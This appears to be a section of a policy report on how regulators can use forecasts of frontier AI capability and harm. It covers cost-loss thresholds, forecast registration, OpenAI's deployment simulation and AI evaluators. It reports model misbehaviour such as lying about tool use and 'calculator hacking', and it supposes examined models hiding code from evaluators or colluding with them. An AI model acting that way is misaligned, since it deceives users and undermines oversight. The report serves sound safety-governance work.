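| A safety margin from past errors | The margin would have covered nearly all earlier misses at a similar distance |
| Outside access to small-run data | An independent analyst can reproduce the forecast |
| Protection against the developer's interest | Someone with no stake in the run makes a separate forecast |

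### From a score to a harm

A forecast of a benchmark score gives a regulator only half of what it needs. Suppose a planned model has a 20% chance of passing a certain level on a hacking test. If models above that level have a 30% chance of enabling a billion-dollar attack, and models below it a 1% chance, the probability of the attack is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.068$$

which is above the 5% line. If the 30% should really be 10%, the answer falls to 2.8% and the precaution is no longer worth its cost. The forecast of the score is the same in both cases.

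*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this second link. Researchers first run trials to measure a model's harmful uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model's help. They then fit a regression from benchmark scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ to the uplift $U$:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Trials with people can take months, while benchmark scores take much less time to collect. The formula would therefore give a quick estimate for each new model, and researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set threshold. This approach is sensible, but fitting the formula requires trials on many more models than there are benchmarks. With ten benchmarks and trials on only ten models, the formula could fit perfectly even if the scores had nothing to do with harm.

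A forecast's usefulness to a regulator also depends on which test it predicts. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy preferred tests of the hardest steps in a specific threat over tests of general skill. It said that Cybench measures a precursor of the most dangerous hacking abilities but doesn't directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a low score is reassuring only if the harm requires the tested skill, because a model that can cause the harm another way could fail the test and still be dangerous.

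The forecaster also has to define the harm as precisely as a benchmark. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) gives an example in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. The condition is that OpenAI deploys a future GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecast is the chance that, if this happens, an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. This wording specifies the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the place and the model's causal role.

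### Registration, and OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

A forecaster who can revise a forecast after seeing the result will usually look accurate. Registering the forecast before the result is known prevents this, and OpenAI has published an unusually detailed example. Its Deployment Simulation estimates how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use.

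This method forecasts a new model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, and it only works once the model has been trained, so it can't help anyone decide whether to train the model. Its way of registering a forecast is worth copying for forecasts on any subject.

For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered estimates for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They also registered the period they would measure and the statistical tests they would use. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new estimates from an improved simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. They then found two mistakes in the registered comparison figures and corrected them.

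The researchers compared their estimates with two alternatives. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts, and covered only nine categories. The table shows how often the simulation did better. The p-value is the chance of an overall advantage at least as large if the method were no better.

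| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing results | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, after seeing results | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Without the record, readers would see only one of these rows. One of the mistakes favoured the researchers' own method, because they had entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 answers instead of 268. They reported this themselves, and they say the final result against difficult prompts doesn't count as confirmation. A regulator should allow forecasts to be updated with new information, but it should always score the first version as well.

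OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

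The method is also unsuited to rare disasters. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

A developer may not want to publish its forecast for an unfinished model. It could instead give an auditor a hash, a short string calculated from the forecast's text. Changing the text would change the hash, so when the developer later reveals the forecast, the auditor can check that it hasn't been altered.

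### Beating a simple rule

The simulation also shows why a regulator should insist on a baseline. Overall, it did no better than assuming no change from the previous model, even though the correlation between predicted and real rates over three releases was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rate in GPT-5.4 differed from the previous model's by less than a factor of 1.5. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the other 11 categories, which is encouraging, but nobody could have known in advance which 11 those would be. For a capability forecast, the natural baseline is the assumption that the existing trend will continue, which participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat.

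A regulator should then ask what the forecast adds to its decisions. Palmer and Richardson measure this on a scale where 1 is the value of a perfect forecast and 0 is the value of knowing only how often the event usually happens:

$$V = \frac{\text{cost with usual frequency} - \text{cost with forecast}}{\text{cost with usual frequency} - \text{cost with perfect forecast}}$$

Suppose 10 of 100 models would each cause a $1 billion loss unless someone paid $50 million for a precaution. A regulator who knows only that 10% of models would cause the loss should take the precaution for all 100, at a total cost of $5 billion. Perfect forecasts would reduce this to $500 million.

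| | Cautious forecaster | Sparing forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 |
| Total cost | $2.45 billion | $4.55 billion |
| Value $V$ | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The cautious forecaster is wrong 21 times and the one who warns sparingly only 9 times, but the cautious forecaster's advice is almost six times as valuable because one missed disaster does as much harm as 20 false alarms. Publishing only the share of correct forecasts would therefore favor the less useful forecaster.

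A forecast's value also depends on who uses it. Palmer and Richardson compared rain forecasts for Europe in the summer of 2014 and found that a single best forecast was worthless to users whose ratio of cost to loss was very low or very high. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users. Regulators worried about catastrophes have very low ratios, so a forecast without a distribution is least useful to them.

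Published scores also let a regulator correct for a forecaster's consistent errors. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that users would in practice base their threshold for acting on a forecaster's past performance. If events that a group rated at 2% to 3% have happened 8% of the time, the regulator should treat the group's next forecast of 2.3% as a reason to act.

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) add this effect to the cost-loss rule in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They assume that people comply with a fraction $q$ of warnings, and that $q$ falls as false alarms become more common. In the simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and $q$ equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. The best threshold is then about 58%, even if the precaution costs almost nothing compared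 with the loss.

Raising the threshold saves less than 5% when events are rare and users are very impatient. A regulator can also compel a developer to comply, so users' impatience is a weaker argument for high thresholds in AI than in weather warnings. But legislators could take that power away after a series of costly pauses. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish honest probabilities and let the decision-maker choose the threshold.

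### How large a safety margin?

Past errors can also show how much to add to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster has made 19 comparable forecasts, and the worst of them was 14 points too low. A new forecast has a median of 62%, and the dangerous level is 75%. Adding 14 points gives 76%, so the regulator should act.

The number of past forecasts limits how much protection this margin gives. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a chance of $1/(n+1)$ of being the largest so far, where $n$ is the number of earlier errors. To keep this chance at or below the line for action, the forecaster needs

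$$n \geq \frac{L}{C} - 1$$

If a margin is set at the largest past error, keeping its chance of failure to 5% takes at least 19 past errors. The model ladder produced eight errors for its larger target, the largest of them 11.1 points, so an 11.1-point margin would fail about one time in nine. That estimate is optimistic because all eight errors came from the same model and are not independent.

The errors used to set the margin must also come from similar forecasts. A margin based on forecasts that extrapolated to seven times the compute is too small for a run a thousand times larger, and no record from before September 2024 would have covered the arrival of reasoning models. Barnett and Thiergart warn that dangerous AI may arrive after too few generations to build up a good record.

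Company frameworks include safety margins but give little explanation of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The review gave the developer 25% for its explanation of how it allows for post-training improvements, partly because the developer said so little about how it had forecast them.

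### Access to the data and the developer's interest

An outsider can't check a forecast without the results of the small runs behind it. In the earlier worked extrapolation, changing one measurement by 0.02 changed the compute needed for a given score by a factor of eight. A developer who chose which runs to report could easily move a forecast that far without inventing any data. The regulator therefore needs the settings and scores of every run in the series, including failed ones.

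Deployment Simulation gives a rough idea of how much a developer's internal data improves a forecast. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations instead of OpenAI's own, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The public data still helped, but with it they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more only 64% of the time.

It is less clear how to obtain such data. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish more about how data, compute and training methods affect capabilities, as Google did in detail in 2022. They consider the commercial risks manageable but don't recommend a legal mandate. Under a voluntary system, however, a company with alarming results has the most reason to keep them private. Giving a regulator confidential access would avoid much of the commercial risk.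 Amodei has also proposed that experts work inside each company with the same access as its employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Even an honest developer has a different threshold from the public's. It pays the full cost of a precaution but would bear only part of the loss from a disaster. If it would bear 10% of the $1 billion loss in the example, the precaution pays for the company only when the probability exceeds

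$$\frac{50}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 0.5$$

So at any probability between 5% and 50%, the precaution is worth its cost to society but not to the company.

Scoring the company's forecasts won't remove this conflict. Suppose its researchers privately believe the probability is 10%, and the company reports 4%. It saves $50 million on the precaution and adds $10 million to its own expected losses. The false report worsens its expected Brier score by only $(0.10-0.04)^2 = 0.0036$. A fine proportional to the score would cancel the $40 million gain only if the fine for the worst possible score were about $11 billion.

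A separate forecast by someone with no stake in the training run is a more realistic protection. The regulator can also compare the forecast it receives with those the developer gives investors or uses to plan spending. If a company tells investors that its next model will transform programming but tells the regulator that it will barely improve on the last one, one of the forecasts is probably wrong. Outsiders should also run the final tests, because a developer can make a low forecast look correct by testing the model carelessly.

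### Testing during training

Regulators could avoid many of these difficulties by relying on tests instead of forecasts. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a test shows that its model has reached a certain ability. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree to such a rule, because the safeguards aren't required until a model reaches that ability.

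Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt imperfect commitments early and keep revising them. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of well-understood accidents. The risks from AI are much more varied and less clearly defined, and future systems have no incident record from which to estimate how often things will go wrong. He thinks solid figures for some of these risks may be impossible to get until dangerous systems already exist. This is a strong argument against waiting for perfect forecasts, but regulators still need rough ones.

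The main objection to if-then commitments is that developers may detect a dangerous ability late. The first warning about Astra's hacking ability came less than four weeks before its release. Developers look for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous one. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, this works only if the gap in compute between the two is large enough, and nobody can yet predict its size. The two abilities might also appear together because both depend on a third.

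*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes forecasts, made during training, of when an ability will appear. To measure false alarms, the researchers trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because the relevant data had been removed or because the network's design had been changed. Measuring the false alarm rate precisely requires many such cases. A warning system that raises no false alarms in ten of them could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But few companies would pay to train a frontier-sized model that could not acquire the ability being forecast.

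A fixed waiting period would at least give testers more time. annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer file the hash of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait before using that version for anything but safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Training would continue during the wait, so the rule would limit how a company could use a dangerous model but wouldn't stop the company from making one.

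### Compute thresholds and reporting duties

Compute thresholds avoid late detection, but they miss capable models trained with less compute and give developers a reason to plan runs just below the limit. Barnett and Thiergart say forecasters should also track changes in network design, data quality and training methods.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the cost of the precaution. A $1 million test that would prevent a $1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%, even if many of the models tested turn out to be harmless. A 0.1% chance of the same loss would be a poor reason to stop a training run.

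Reporting duties are even less burdensome and give regulators information they could use to score forecasts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An incident report comes too late to prevent the incident, and a department without expert staff may not recognise a worrying risk assessment.

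In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports, verified by outside auditors, on how companies divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Such reports would make it harder to hide a large training run, but a forecaster would still need the test results to predict how capable the resulting model will be.

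### Abaluck's AI forecasters

Abaluck proposes that AI systems make the forecasts and that these forecasts trigger regulation directly. A government agency or its contractor would run several "evaluators", built on different frontier models. Each would have read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. It would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, assuming the company continued its planned work. If the estimated chance rose above a set level, the company would have to pause until the estimate fell back below that level.

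This arrangement would meet several of the requirements. The forecasts would come from outside the company, use its internal data and cover harms as well as scores. They could change within days of a surprising result, whereas a survey of experts takes weeks. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would work in sealed computing environments and release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies that deliberately hid information could lose their permission to train models, and their staff could face criminal charges.

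The accuracy of the forecasts is much less clear. In June 2026, Abaluck rated the best AI forecasters about level with the median member of the public and below superforecasters. He therefore wants the evaluators to show first that they can forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents, and wants superforecasters used alongside them until they do. The gap has since closed on one general test, but that test doesn't measure forecasts of AI progress.

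People who forecast short-term questions accurately may not be accurate about disasters. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. Accurate forecasters gave estimates at both ends of the range, so their records were no guide to whose estimates to trust.

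Acting on these forecasts would also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the evaluators make 40 forecasts in a year and ten trigger a pause. Those ten were about what would happen if the work continued, so nobody can score them once it stops. The record would look the same whether all ten pauses had prevented disasters or none had. The regulator could learn more by later completing some of the paused work under strict containment and testing the result, but that would be expensive and sometimes too dangerous.

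Companies would also change their behavior in response to the forecasts. Abaluck says that if they became more careful, the forecasts would have achieved their purpose. But they might also learn which research notes raise the estimate and stop writing them. The frontier models being examined might hide code from the evaluators or collude with them, and Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent such evasion.

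He doesn't say what probability should trigger a pause, except that a 10% chance of an extinction event within a year would require immediate action. This is a large gap in the proposal, because the threshold under the cost-loss rule varies widely with the cost of a pause and the value placed on the loss. AI evaluators would be worth testing now as advisers, but they would need a track record they don't yet have before being given the power to stop companies automatically.

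### Which decisions can use a forecast now

The accuracy a forecast needs depends on what a mistake would cost and whether the regulator can reverse the decision. The table gives illustrative costs and the line for each decision if the possible loss is $1 billion. The last cost is the earlier estimate for a leading training run, and it assumes that stopping the run would waste all of that money.

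| Decision | Cost | Line | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff a team of evaluators | $2 million | 0.2% | A trend and a rough range of dates |
| Order extra tests during a run | $5 million | 0.5% | Planned compute, or a trend close to a dangerous level |
| Require stronger security before a run | $50 million | 5% | A registered distribution with a safety margin |
| Delay a release | $200 million | 20% | Tests of the finished model |
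| Stop a run | $500 million | 50% | Tests during the run and an independent forecast of the rest |

The first two decisions hardly depend on the forecast's accuracy. A regulator can hire evaluators and order tests for every frontier model, because doing so unnecessarily costs little. A forecast mainly helps it decide which experts to hire and when. Existing methods may be accurate enough for deciding whether to require stronger security if the planned run closely resembles earlier ones and the forecaster knows the errors of enough past forecasts to set a margin.

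Stopping a run is the hardest case, partly because the losses that would justify it could far exceed $1 billion. For a possible loss of $100 billion, the threshold for stopping falls from 50% to 0.5%. By the rule for safety margins, a forecaster would need 199 comparable past errors to show that the danger was below that threshold, and nobody has close to that many for frontier models. Requiring such proof before every run would in practice stop them all, while ignoring the risk until someone proved it would allow runs that fail the cost-loss test. A regulator could instead let a run continue in stages, with a test and a new forecast before each one. Each forecast would then extrapolate much less far, and the regulator would know its error before the next decision.
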